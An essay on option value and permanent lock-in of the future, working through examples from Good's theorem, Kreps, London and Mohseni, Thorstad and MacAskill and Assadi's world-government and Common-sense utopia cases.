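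Σₑ *P*(*e*) maxₐ Σₛ *P*(*s*|*e*) *U*(*a*, *s*) ≥ Σₑ *P*(*e*) Σₛ *P*(*s*|*e*) *U*(*a*\*, *s*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) *U*(*a*\*, *s*)

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of acting now. They are equal, so that the information is worth nothing, exactly when *a*\* would remain one of the best acts whatever the evidence showed.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) lists the main conditions for the theorem. The information must be free, the person's choice must not affect which state of the world is actual, and the person must expect to remain consistent over time. Information can also be harmful because of how others respond to it, and the theorem can fail for someone with only imprecise probabilities. Waiting to decide about lock-in is seldom free, so we had to include the risk of disaster separately in our calculation.

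A less obvious condition is a bigger problem here. The same *U* appears on both sides, so whoever acts on the evidence must want the same things as whoever decides to wait. Someone with fixed values can always ignore unhelpful evidence and take the 60, but later generations with different values may use good evidence to choose the option we consider worse. If their *q* is 10 per cent, waiting is worth only 44 by our standards, even without any risk of disaster.

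### Paying for options one may never want

People often want to keep their options open without being able to say what they expect to learn. David Kreps proposed a theory of this preference for flexibility in 1979. He considered how someone ranks *menus*, meaning sets of options to choose from later. For example, a person booking a table might prefer a restaurant that serves only steak to one that serves only chicken. Many people with that preference would like a restaurant serving both even more, because they might feel like chicken on the day. If they judged each restaurant only by its best dish, they would rank the one serving both no higher than the steakhouse.

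Kreps assumed that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus one can form from a finite list of options. He added two axioms:

- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- If adding certain options to a menu does not improve it, adding them does not improve any larger menu that contains it.

He proved that anyone who satisfies these conditions ranks menus as if they had a list of possible future tastes, found the best option on the menu *M* for each taste *s*, and added up the values of those options: *V*(*M*) = Σₛ max *U*(*x*, *s*), where the maximum is over the options *x* in *M*. Ulysses would reject the first axiom, because he thought he was better off without the option of steering towards the Sirens.

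This theorem does not show that people value openness only because they are unsure what they will want. A person who values options for their own sake can rank menus in exactly the same way as a person who is merely unsure of their future tastes. The rule of Pattanaik and Xu, who rank sets by counting their options, also satisfies both axioms. Suppose there are three constitutions and three possible future tastes, each of which gives 1 to a different constitution and 0 to the other two. The value of every menu is then the number of constitutions on it. To tell the two people apart, we would have to ask whether they would still value an option after becoming certain that nobody would ever want it.

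### Learning about values as well as facts

Good's theorem covers learning about facts, but people considering lock-in may be more uncertain about what is worth having than about the facts. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for that uncertainty. They model someone who has described an option only roughly and could pause to distinguish different versions of it. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see a choice between splitting it and fighting over it. If they stop to think, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the rind. One way of splitting the orange gives both of them what they care about most.

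Suppose a society values a rough plan, such as settling other planets, at 60. On reflection, it will distinguish two versions of the plan. Before reflecting, it is in effect choosing a mixture of the two, whose value is a weighted average of theirs. The better version is worth at least as much as this average, and more if the two versions differ in value. So if the versions turn out to be worth 70 and 50, and the rough plan was an even mixture, the society gains 10 points by choosing the better version.

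To show that the *expected* gain is positive, London and Mohseni assume that reflection involves no loss and that there is some chance the two versions differ in value. They also assume the *refinement reflection principle*, under which the value a person now assigns to an option equals the value they expect, on average, to assign to it after reflection. This principle is a version of Hanson's point that rational learners should not expect to change their minds in a particular direction.

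In a further theorem, they assume that each round of reflection causes a fixed loss of value. If the expected gain shrinks with each round, people should continue until the next gain would be smaller than the loss. For example, if the first three rounds have expected gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 points and each causes a loss of 3, people should reflect twice and then act, for an expected net gain of 9. This supports delaying a lock-in for some time, but not forever.

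Whether the result applies to later generations depends on whose values are used to measure the gain. The proof uses the values people hold *after* reflection. Suppose both versions of the plan are really worth 60, but a passing fashion leads later people to value one at 70 and the other at 50. Upward and downward changes are equally likely, so the reflection principle still holds and the formula still gives a gain of 10 points, even though nothing has improved by our standards. Random drift in values would therefore produce the same apparent benefit as real insight.

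London and Mohseni avoid this by setting aside experiences that transform a person's preferences and modeling only people who work out more precisely what they are already committed to. Some moral change fits this description. Britons who already thought slavery blameworthy were applying that standard when they turned against their own country's slave trade. But a later generation with entirely different values would not be refining ours, however much it reflected.

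The orange also suggests that rivals should reflect before they permanently divide the future between them. London and Mohseni consider *Nash bargaining*, a standard model in which two parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains. If one party cares only about the seeds and the other only about the rind, each can get twice as much as from an even split. The general claim that both parties expect to gain from reflecting first needs a better proof. London and Mohseni's proof assumes that neither party does worse when more deals become possible, but Kalai and Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that Nash bargaining does not guarantee this. Still, two powers that made an even split of space permanent could easily miss a division that both would prefer.

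### Bad deciders will not use the option

The most serious objection to relying on option value comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good argue that we should keep civilisation going, because later generations could choose to end it but nobody could restart it. The forum writer Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, replies that people in a dystopia are very unlikely to have both the power and the motivation to stop it, because a society whose people had both would probably not be a dystopia.

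*The option value of civilization* gives a crude formula that helps locate the disagreement. It multiplies the probability that the world turns out well by how good it would be and by the chance that future people let it continue, then subtracts the matching product for a world that turns out badly. Suppose the world is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and people would always let a good world continue. If they would end a bad one 80 per cent of the time, the expected value is 50 − 10 = 40, but if they would end it only 5 per cent of the time, the expected value is 50 − 47.5 = 2.5. Winston thinks the second case is closer to the truth.

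Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whom Winston quotes, argue that people who would decline on moral grounds to settle space would probably settle it decently if they went ahead, so their option to decline adds little. Most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than people today. Lukas Gloor combines the two points when he writes that future people will follow their careful reflections "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

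The same problem can arise when the choice is between lock-in and openness, and a single figure for *q* hides it. Suppose the present arrangements are again worth 60, but the alternative has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny worth −1,000. Later deciders choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. If they are equally likely to make a mistake whether the alternative is good or a tyranny, waiting is worth about 82, leaving aside the risk of disaster. But if they always choose correctly when the alternative is good and never when it is a tyranny, perhaps because the would-be tyrants are then the ones choosing, waiting is worth −10. Although *q* is 90 per cent in both versions, the value of waiting depends most on how people will choose when the stakes are highest.

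Two comments on Winston's essay extend the objection. One is that keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control and ending up in the worst case. The other is that the argument works best when the person who has the options is also the one valuing them, and humanity is a very different agent from any one of its members. For example, beings who wanted only to make paperclips might pause for a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue, but that would give the rest of us no reason to feel reassured.

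One reply is that Winston's argument doesn't threaten option value in general, because it concerns only the prevention of extinction. A commenter complains that the essay's title suggests a broader target, which is fair. Extinction leaves nobody to make bad choices, so when we compare survival with extinction, bad deciders count only against survival. But when we compare lock-in now with openness, they can count against either option, because the people who lock in the future may also choose badly. If the people now in power would make something worth 10 permanent, even leaving the future to chance, which is worth 54, would be much better. The objection supports early lock-in only if we have reason to trust present deciders more than later ones, and we may have the least reason to trust those who most want to make their own values permanent.

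Gloor thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even after long reflection there would be harms left to prevent, and future people may discover considerations that change which harms seem worst. He also suggests that futures in which many people eventually conclude that creating good lives matters a great deal may tend to contain more value by that standard. If so, such a future would be better by that standard than it looks to someone still uncertain.

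Another reply is that the people in charge of the future may mean well and still make serious mistakes. The Republicans who voted for the Corwin Amendment mostly disapproved of slavery, yet they were willing to protect it for ever. People like this have a great deal to learn and can use new evidence, so option value is largest in the futures they run, and history suggests that such futures are common. But this reply does not address the worst outcomes. If a small chance of tyranny accounts for most of the expected loss, that loss is little reduced by the possibility that better-meaning people in other futures will correct their mistakes. It may then be wise to block the worst outcomes permanently while leaving the rest of the choice open, if anyone can design institutions that do so.

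Options can also disappear regardless of anyone's motives. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Winston also quotes, points out that people could lose the ability to coordinate if they settled distant parts of space before reflecting together.

### Why this does not make lock-in bad in itself

In these examples, waiting is valuable only because it allows better decisions. The OECD chapter similarly treats a forest's quasi-option value as what a planner can gain by deciding well, not as a part of the forest's total economic value to be added to the value of its timber or wildlife. If waiting is worth 72, that figure already includes the quasi-option value of 18, so adding the 18 would count the benefit of learning twice.

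Option value also disappears when we cannot learn anything more. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article on social movement strategy, notes that reversibility does not matter to people who are certain what their strategies are worth or who cannot find out. If our society already knew the alternative was worth 20, it could lock in 60 today, whereas waiting would give it only 54. If society knew the alternative was worth 100, it should adopt it permanently today and avoid the risk of disaster. Anyone who thinks lock-in is bad in itself would still see a loss in both cases.

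In the original example, the society that waits also locks in its future, but a generation later and at a value of either 100 or 60. If we deduct 5 points from every permanent future to reflect the view that permanence is bad in itself, locking in now is worth 55 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. The gap grows only from 12 to 12.5, because the deduction applies to both options. Someone who objects to permanence as such therefore has much the same objection to the society that waited and chose well.

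## A world government that removes a risk of extinction and makes life 5 per cent worse

An open society may be destroyed before it learns anything, so people may want to lock in an arrangement simply because it is safe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine such a choice. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk that bioterrorists cause human extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But the new government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control over citizens, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

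MacAskill and Assadi think the governments should refuse. A world government might also restrain the kind of competition Assadi has warned about elsewhere, but in this case its only benefit is safety from bioterrorism.

### Survival and quality

To analyse such choices, MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a *baseline*, which here means carrying on without a world government. They need two quantities for an action *x*:

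- *P*(*x*) is the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs if people do *x*.
- *K*(*x*) is the expected value of the future if people do *x* and no existential catastrophe occurs.

*P*(*b*) and *K*(*b*) are the same quantities for the baseline *b*. If a future after a catastrophe is worth nothing, the difference that *x* makes to expected value is:

[*P*(*x*) − *P*(*b*)] *K*(*b*) + *P*(*x*) [*K*(*x*) − *K*(*b*)]

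The first term is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

Let a surviving open future be worth 1, so *K*(*b*) = 1 and *K*(*x*) = 0.95. If bioterrorism is the only danger, *P*(*b*) = 0.99 and *P*(*x*) = 1. The existential impact is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The total is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so forming the government loses 4 per cent of the value of a surviving open future.

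Dangers in later centuries do not reverse this result. Suppose humanity has only an even chance of surviving them, with or without the government. The existential impact then shrinks to 0.005 and the trajectory impact to −0.025, for a total of −0.02. The loss is half as large because there is less future to make better or worse.

A larger risk this century, *r*, could justify the government. If the government removes all of the risk, the choice is between 0.95 with it and 1 − *r* without it, so *r* would have to exceed 5 per cent. If the government could only halve the risk, *r* would have to exceed about 9.5 per cent.

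The result also depends on the 5 per cent loss lasting. If the government's harmful effects faded and affected only the first tenth of the future's value, they would reduce the total by 0.5 per cent, and a government that prevents a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be worth having. The harm would equal the benefit if it affected a fifth of the future's value. People who doubt that any institution can last for millions of years therefore have less reason to fear such a government.

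### A danger that returns every century

Terrorists might still have these weapons in later centuries. Suppose the 1 per cent risk recurs every century and only the world government reduces it. An open society's chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 95.1 per cent for five centuries and 94.1 per cent for six.

If nearly all the value of the future lies after the dangerous period, the government's only advantage is a better chance of surviving that period. The open society is then still very slightly better if the danger lasts five centuries, but worse if it lasts six.

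The result depends on when value is assumed to occur. If every century is equally valuable, the better life in the early centuries counts for more. The open society still falls behind in the sixth century alone, but its cumulative total stays ahead until the tenth. Humanity should therefore do without the world government if it were bound to die out within nine centuries for some other reason.

The assumption that nothing else reduces the risk matters more. Suppose better vaccines and air filters halve the risk each century, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. The open society then has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the risk for ever, so removing it is not worth making life 5 per cent worse, however long the future lasts.

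In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) distinguishes the *period risk* of a catastrophe in one century from the *cumulative risk* of at least one catastrophe over many centuries. If the period risk is *r* in every century, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. A period risk of 1 per cent gives a cumulative risk of 63 per cent over a hundred centuries.

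Thorstad thinks people who confuse cumulative risk with the risk per century exaggerate how much good they can do. His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which would mean 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom inferred that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct for cumulative risk. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving those billion years, the risk in each century would have to be no more than about two in a million. Most pessimists put the risk this century at between 15 and 20 per cent, so even a tiny reduction in cumulative risk would require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

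It is easy to underestimate the world government's protection, because the 1 per cent is the risk it removes in a single century. If the danger never goes away and the protection never lapses, the government greatly reduces the cumulative risk.

Protection over such long periods is hard to achieve by ordinary means. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem, in which each generation has to make sacrifices for people it will never meet and cannot monitor or punish later ones. A few careless generations can undo the work of many careful ones. If the target is a one-in-a-million risk per century, a generation that runs a one-in-ten risk uses up the allowance for 100,000 centuries.

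The best reason for wanting *something* to be permanent is that a government nobody can abolish could keep the risk of extinction low even when a particular generation would rather spend the money on itself. Thorstad asks whether there are ethical limits on binding later people who had no voice in the agreement, which is the complaint people make about eternity clauses. But that complaint doesn't rule out all entrenchment. People who drop a ban on weapons that could kill everyone may not live to restore it, so later generations have a strong interest in the ban being permanent. They have no such interest in the government's other powers over their lives being permanent, unless the ban can't work without those powers.

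### When bioterrorism is not the only danger

Humanity may also face nuclear war, asteroids and dangers that nobody has thought of. Thorstad shows that lowering biological risk brings much less benefit when these other risks are large. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by a hundredth of its existing level. On their highest estimate of that risk, 2 per cent a century, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk is 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50, or to $250 if the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century.

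Another of Thorstad's papers, *High risk, low reward*, contains a simple model that we can adapt to the world government. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and the total risk *r* never changes. The expected value of the future is then:

*v* [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the whole future is only that of four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

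Suppose first that bioterrorism is the only danger, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every century, so that the open future is worth 99 centuries. A government that removed the risk in this century alone would raise this to 100, but the permanent 5 per cent loss would reduce it to 95. This is 4 centuries worse than staying open, in line with MacAskill and Assadi's verdict. But if the government removed the risk in all centuries, the expected value would be infinite. *High risk, low reward* points this out, and its author adds that he knows of no proposal that could eliminate existential risk for good.

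The next table shows the value of the future if the government permanently removes the 1 per cent risk from bioterrorism while other risks remain. The unit is the value of a century like this one, and the figures are 5 per cent lower than they would otherwise be because life is worse under the government.

| Other risks per century | Open society | World government |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | infinite |
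| 0.1% | 90 | 949 |
| 1% | 49 | 94 |
| 10% | 8.09 | 8.55 |
| 20% | 3.76 | 3.80 |
| 30% | 2.23 | 2.22 |

If the other risks of extinction are low, bioterrorism is the main obstacle to an extremely long future, and removing it is well worth making life 5 per cent worse. The government does little good if those risks are high, because something else will probably kill everyone before long. At low levels of risk, cutting the total risk of extinction by a twentieth lengthens the expected future by just enough to make up for a 5 per cent loss of quality. A government that cuts the total risk by more than that is worth having, as long as its protection lasts.

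A more dangerous world may not strengthen the case for making sacrifices for safety. *High risk, low reward* explains why by comparing two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first faces this danger for a weekend, with a long life to follow, and should give up a lot to survive it. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

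Many people who think the present risk is high expect it to fall to a very low level within a few centuries. *High risk, low reward* calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis and finds the arguments for it weak, but argues that without it pessimists will struggle to show that reducing risk has astronomical value. Yet if the 1 per cent danger from bioterrorism lasts only two centuries, an open society has a 98 per cent chance of escaping it, and a world government that makes life 5 per cent worse forever would lose more than it saves. So people who expect the danger to pass have a strong reason to seek protection, but little reason to accept a permanent sacrifice for it.

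### A government with an end date

A temporary government might be better than either option. Suppose it lasts for one century and then dissolves unless people renew it. If nearly all value lies after that century, making the century 5 per cent worse barely reduces the total, and the government still saves the 1 per cent of the future that bioterrorism would have put at risk. People can renew the government if the danger persists and let it lapse once there are good vaccines. MacAskill and Assadi similarly recommend that major international laws and treaties contain explicit reauthorisation clauses.

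The government might refuse to dissolve. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay for another twenty, and by then has AI that can entrench the regime indefinitely. If *t* is the probability that a temporary government becomes permanent, the expected loss is 0.05*t* and the benefit is 0.01, so the attempt is worthwhile if *t* is below 20 per cent. But a government that seized permanent power would probably be much worse than the one in the original case. If it destroyed 90 per cent of the future's value, *t* would have to be below about 1.1 per cent.

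These comparisons make it fairly clear that the problem with the original government is that people permanently lose diversity and freedom. The same loss for a century would be tolerable. If permanence is also bad in itself, by 1 point out of 100, the one-off extinction risk needed to justify the government rises only from 5 to 6 per cent.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's *maxipok* rule gives the opposite answer. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. That probability is 100 per cent with the government and 99 per cent without it. Losing 5 per cent of the future's value is not a drastic loss of humanity's potential, so the future under the government is still OK and the loss doesn't count against it. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes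 this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

As a reason for concentrating on catastrophe, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in value. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into an assumption they call *Dichotomy*, which holds that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and the other with very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future outside them.

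The argument from Dichotomy to Maxipok also assumes that people can meaningfully change the probability of landing in the bad cluster, and that differences in value within a cluster are very small compared with the difference between the clusters. On these assumptions, any action that does nearly as much good as possible must do most of that good by preventing catastrophe.

But "very small" has to mean small relative to the changes in probability that people can bring about. Suppose every good future is worth between 95 and 100 and every bad one about 0, so that the gap between the two clusters is at least nineteen times the width of the good one. The world government would still be a mistake, because it lowers the value of a good future from 100 to 95 in exchange for a single percentage point of probability. Maxipok would be safe here only if good futures differed from one another by less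 than about 1 per cent.

Some people defend Dichotomy by arguing that decent societies eventually converge on the best one, or that value has an upper limit that most surviving societies would approach. Others argue that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to those uses have much value. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may divide space between them. If some used their share superbly and others wasted theirs, the future could have almost any value between the extremes, depending on how much each group controlled.

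They also argue that being unsure about Dichotomy is a reason to act as if it were false. Suppose that if Dichotomy is true, all good futures are equally valuable, so the world government makes the future no worse and forming it raises expected value by 0.01. If Dichotomy is false, forming it lowers expected value by 0.04. The governments would then have to be more than 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy before forming it.

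MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that good futures might be worth far more if Dichotomy is true than if it is false. If they were worth ten times as much, a confidence of about 29 per cent would be enough, rather than 80 per cent. But it is unclear how to compare amounts of value across moral theories. Anyone who gives a theory extra weight because it makes the stakes ten times higher should presumably also consider theories that make them a thousand or a million times higher, and the decision would then depend on the least plausible theories. This seems a good reason to distrust the lower figure, though it doesn't show that 80 per cent is right.

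### How often the rule would mislead

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his Effective Altruism Forum remarks, Cotton-Barratt objects that Maxipok is a heuristic. Bostrom himself called it, at best, a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt would judge such a rule by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow, so an example in which it fails is not enough for him to discard it. He wants practical guidance for finding something better.

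He also suggests a weaker version of Dichotomy, that most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10 per cent of the value that was possible without them. A loss of that size is an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok already counts against such lock-ins. He allows for exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that will use its half well and one that will not.

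The suggestion changes what Maxipok implies about world governments in general. In the original case, everybody knows that the government will make life exactly 5 per cent worse, but nobody choosing a real government could know this. If there were a 3 per cent chance that the government would become a tyranny that destroyed nine-tenths of the future's value, forming it would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Maxipok would then imply that people should refuse to form it, and the same holds for any chance of such a tyranny above 1 per cent.

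So Maxipok is less dangerous in practice than the example suggests. But Cotton-Barratt presents the 10 per cent figure as one he finds intuitively appealing, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that *most* lock-ins are so destructive. The figure also covers only lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes, so it gives no reason to object to a good arrangement for being permanent.

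MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing Bostrom's Maxipok rule with a policy of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that happen. They would give priority to every decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, and the world government would change it by forty times that much. Their advice is harder to follow than Maxipok because people have to judge which lock-ins are bad and by how much. Maxipok also has the advantage that rival states can agree to prevent extinction even if they disagree about what a good future would be like. It is most reliable when one option is far more likely than another to end in catastrophe. When the risks differ by only a percentage point, people also have to consider how good the surviving world would be.

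## A happy society that stops well short of the best possible

People living under the world government would know what they had lost, but a permanent society might forgo far more than 5 per cent of the future's possible value and still give its citizens nothing to complain about. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi describe a future they call *Common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They settle conflicts by bargaining, science advances without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and neither animals nor artificial minds suffer much.

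Suppose this society makes its size and way of life permanent, and nobody in it ever becomes less happy or less free. How much it loses depends on how value grows with the amount of a good thing, and theories of value differ greatly about this.

### If value grows with resources

People could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that these could support a vast number of happy lives, so every year of delay in settling them loses an enormous amount of value. The argument fits a *linear* axiology, on which the most value people can achieve grows in proportion to their resources. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. On this view, if Common-sense utopia uses one star system, it achieves at most about one part in 10²² of the value that was possible.

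Nearly all of this loss consists of people who never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". Anyone who agrees will think that leaving the stars unsettled is no loss, and that the only loss from permanence is the improvements the society's own citizens would have enjoyed.

Even for total utilitarians, delaying space settlement is much less bad than ruling it out forever. Bostrom concluded that they should care more about whether settlement eventually happens than about how soon. A society that stayed at home for a thousand years while it decided what to do would lose a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years, whereas a permanent ban would lose nearly all of it.

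Settling every star might not be enough, because on a linear axiology it also matters what people do with each one. MacAskill and Assadi consider the claim that the best uses of resources produce far more value than almost all other likely uses. They take "far more" to mean that the other worthwhile uses yield, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. If the claim is true, a civilisation that filled the accessible universe with copies of Common-sense utopia could still lose more than 99.9 per cent of the possible value.

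The evidence for the claim comes mostly from human pleasures, and it is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also compare ten years as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best *possible* experience followed by almost ten neutral years. They think the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse. If so, the best possible experience is not much more than a thousand times as good as the best that people have now.

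Humans may be a poor guide, though. Evolution has probably made our agonies stronger than our joys, because a predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, and nothing can improve those chances as much so quickly. Other kinds of mind might not have this limitation. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the claim, while *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, treats it as likely. Agnosticism seems more reasonable, because the claim concerns ways of using resources that nobody has tried or perhaps even imagined.

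### If value has a ceiling

On a *bounded* axiology, more happiness always makes the world better, but the total value cannot exceed some limit. For example, let *n* be the number of star systems that each contain a Common-sense utopia, and let the value of the future be 1 − e^(−*n*). One such society achieves 63 per cent of the maximum and three achieve 95 per cent, so all the other stars together could add only the remaining 5 per cent.

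The main reason to believe in a ceiling is an intuition about gambles. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. On the linear view, a future worth 10²² Common-sense utopias would justify the gamble, because the gamble would be worth 10¹⁹ of them.

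This is strong evidence against the linear view, if the intuition is about value at all, but it doesn't show that Common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles of this kind. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. So refusing the 0.1 per cent chance shows only that the better future is no more than a thousand times as good as Common-sense utopia. Common-sense utopia could have just 0.2 per cent of the value of the best future, and refusing would still be right. To show that it achieves more than half of the possible value, one would have to refuse the gamble even if the chance of extinction were only 50 per cent.

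People may also have this intuition because they fail to imagine 10²² stars, or because they think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives even when the gamble has the higher value. Or they may object to the size of the risk, which is a view about how to make decisions, not about how good the outcomes are.

### Aliens, ancestors and hells

If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, the right choice today can depend on people we'll never meet. Consider another curve with a limit of 1, *n*/(1 + *n*). If the universe contains nobody else, a guaranteed Common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of a thousand of them is worth about 0.1, so people should take the guarantee. But if a million such societies exist on distant planets, or existed long ago, the gamble adds about a hundred times as much expected value as the guarantee. It seems absurd that people would need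 to know about ancient or alien civilisations before deciding whether to risk their own.

MacAskill and Assadi add that if there are enough people elsewhere, humanity could change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost a straight line. The best actions under the bounded view would then be much the same as under the linear one.

However, this does not hold for the curve 1 − e^(−*n*). With this curve, adding *n* societies to a universe that already has *N* increases its value by e^(−*N*) × (1 − e^(−*n*)). The existing societies shrink every possible gain by the same factor, so they never change which gamble is best, and one more society still provides 63 per cent of the most that humanity could add. Someone who wants a ceiling but doesn't want to worry about aliens could choose this curve. The trouble is that the badness of suffering grows exponentially under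 it. If a society as bad as Common-sense utopia is good counts as *n* = −1, its value is about −1.7. Ten of them have a value of about −22,000, nearly 13,000 times as bad as one.

Badness probably doesn't grow that fast, but it doesn't seem to level off either. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. They find it plausible that ten times as many such beings would be ten times as bad. In that case, people facing this future should risk the larger hell only if the alternative is a painless end to civilisation with a probability above 90 per cent. (The essay puts the threshold at "less than 0.1", which fits the probability of the larger hell.)

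If goodness has a ceiling not far above Common-sense utopia and badness grows with resources, a universe devoted to suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of it would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to doubt the bounded view. But anyone who accepts both assumptions and expects humanity to survive should find a permanent Common-sense utopia very attractive, because it would rule out the worst futures with little loss of value.

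Some philosophers might prefer to apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds to the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view can favour an option whose outcomes for the universe are worse all the way from the worst case to the best. Suppose a distant civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One action adds 5 either way, leaving the universe at 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the civilisation is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if it is worth 10, leaving the universe at 16 or 6. The second action gives the universe better prospects, since its worst case is 6 rather than 5 and its best case is 16 rather than 15. But someone who caps humanity's own contribution may choose the first action because it never does harm.

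It also matters whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the curve. Suppose people settle all 10²² systems and one system's worth of what they create is terrible. If we subtract first, this future is worth almost 1, the maximum. If we apply the curve to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth 1 and the bad −0.63, for a total of 0.37. A single flawless Common-sense utopia that never spread beyond its own system would be better, at 0.63. Subtracting first also has odd results. A million galaxies of agony, with just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out, would be worth 0, but adding one Common-sense utopia would raise the value to 0.63.

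### How one mistake could cost most of the value

*No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the value of the best feasible future, meaning one that would come about if things went exceptionally well. A society in which everyone is rich and free could still fall far short of that by getting one moral question wrong.

For example, the citizens of Common-sense utopia might treat artificial minds as property. This could be a serious mistake even if the minds didn't suffer, because they might have had much better lives. But if the citizens gave them the vote, fast-growing artificial populations might soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. People who think that only pleasure matters would regard a world of striving and friendship as a waste of resources, while people who value knowledge and autonomy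 would see little worth in a world of blissful machines. The citizens might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view, though they don't say which answers are right.

They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the *product* of several scores between 0 and 1. A society that scored 0.95 each for happiness, freedom, diversity and fairness but 0.05 for its treatment of artificial minds would have an average score of 0.77 but a product of only 0.04. If five scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

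Much of this pessimism comes from assuming that the five scores are independent. The habits that help a society get one moral question right, such as listening to critics, probably help it with others. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the expected product is 1/6, and the chance that it exceeds one half is about 13 per cent, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when the scores are independent. Goods might also add up, at least in part, instead of multiplying, so that great happiness could make up for a lack of diversity. The model therefore shows only how a single failure could ruin an otherwise splendid future.

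### Aiming at the target, or trading towards it

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers build thousands of aircraft because they aim to. In *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would aim at the best future in the same way. That would require most people with power to form accurate views about what is good and to want to act on them.

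They think this is unlikely, even if nothing prevents people from reflecting. People with different values agree about health and wealth today because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for, and may discover that they want very different worlds. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them so alien that they don't care about them, or may refuse to learn them for fear of having to change. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions.

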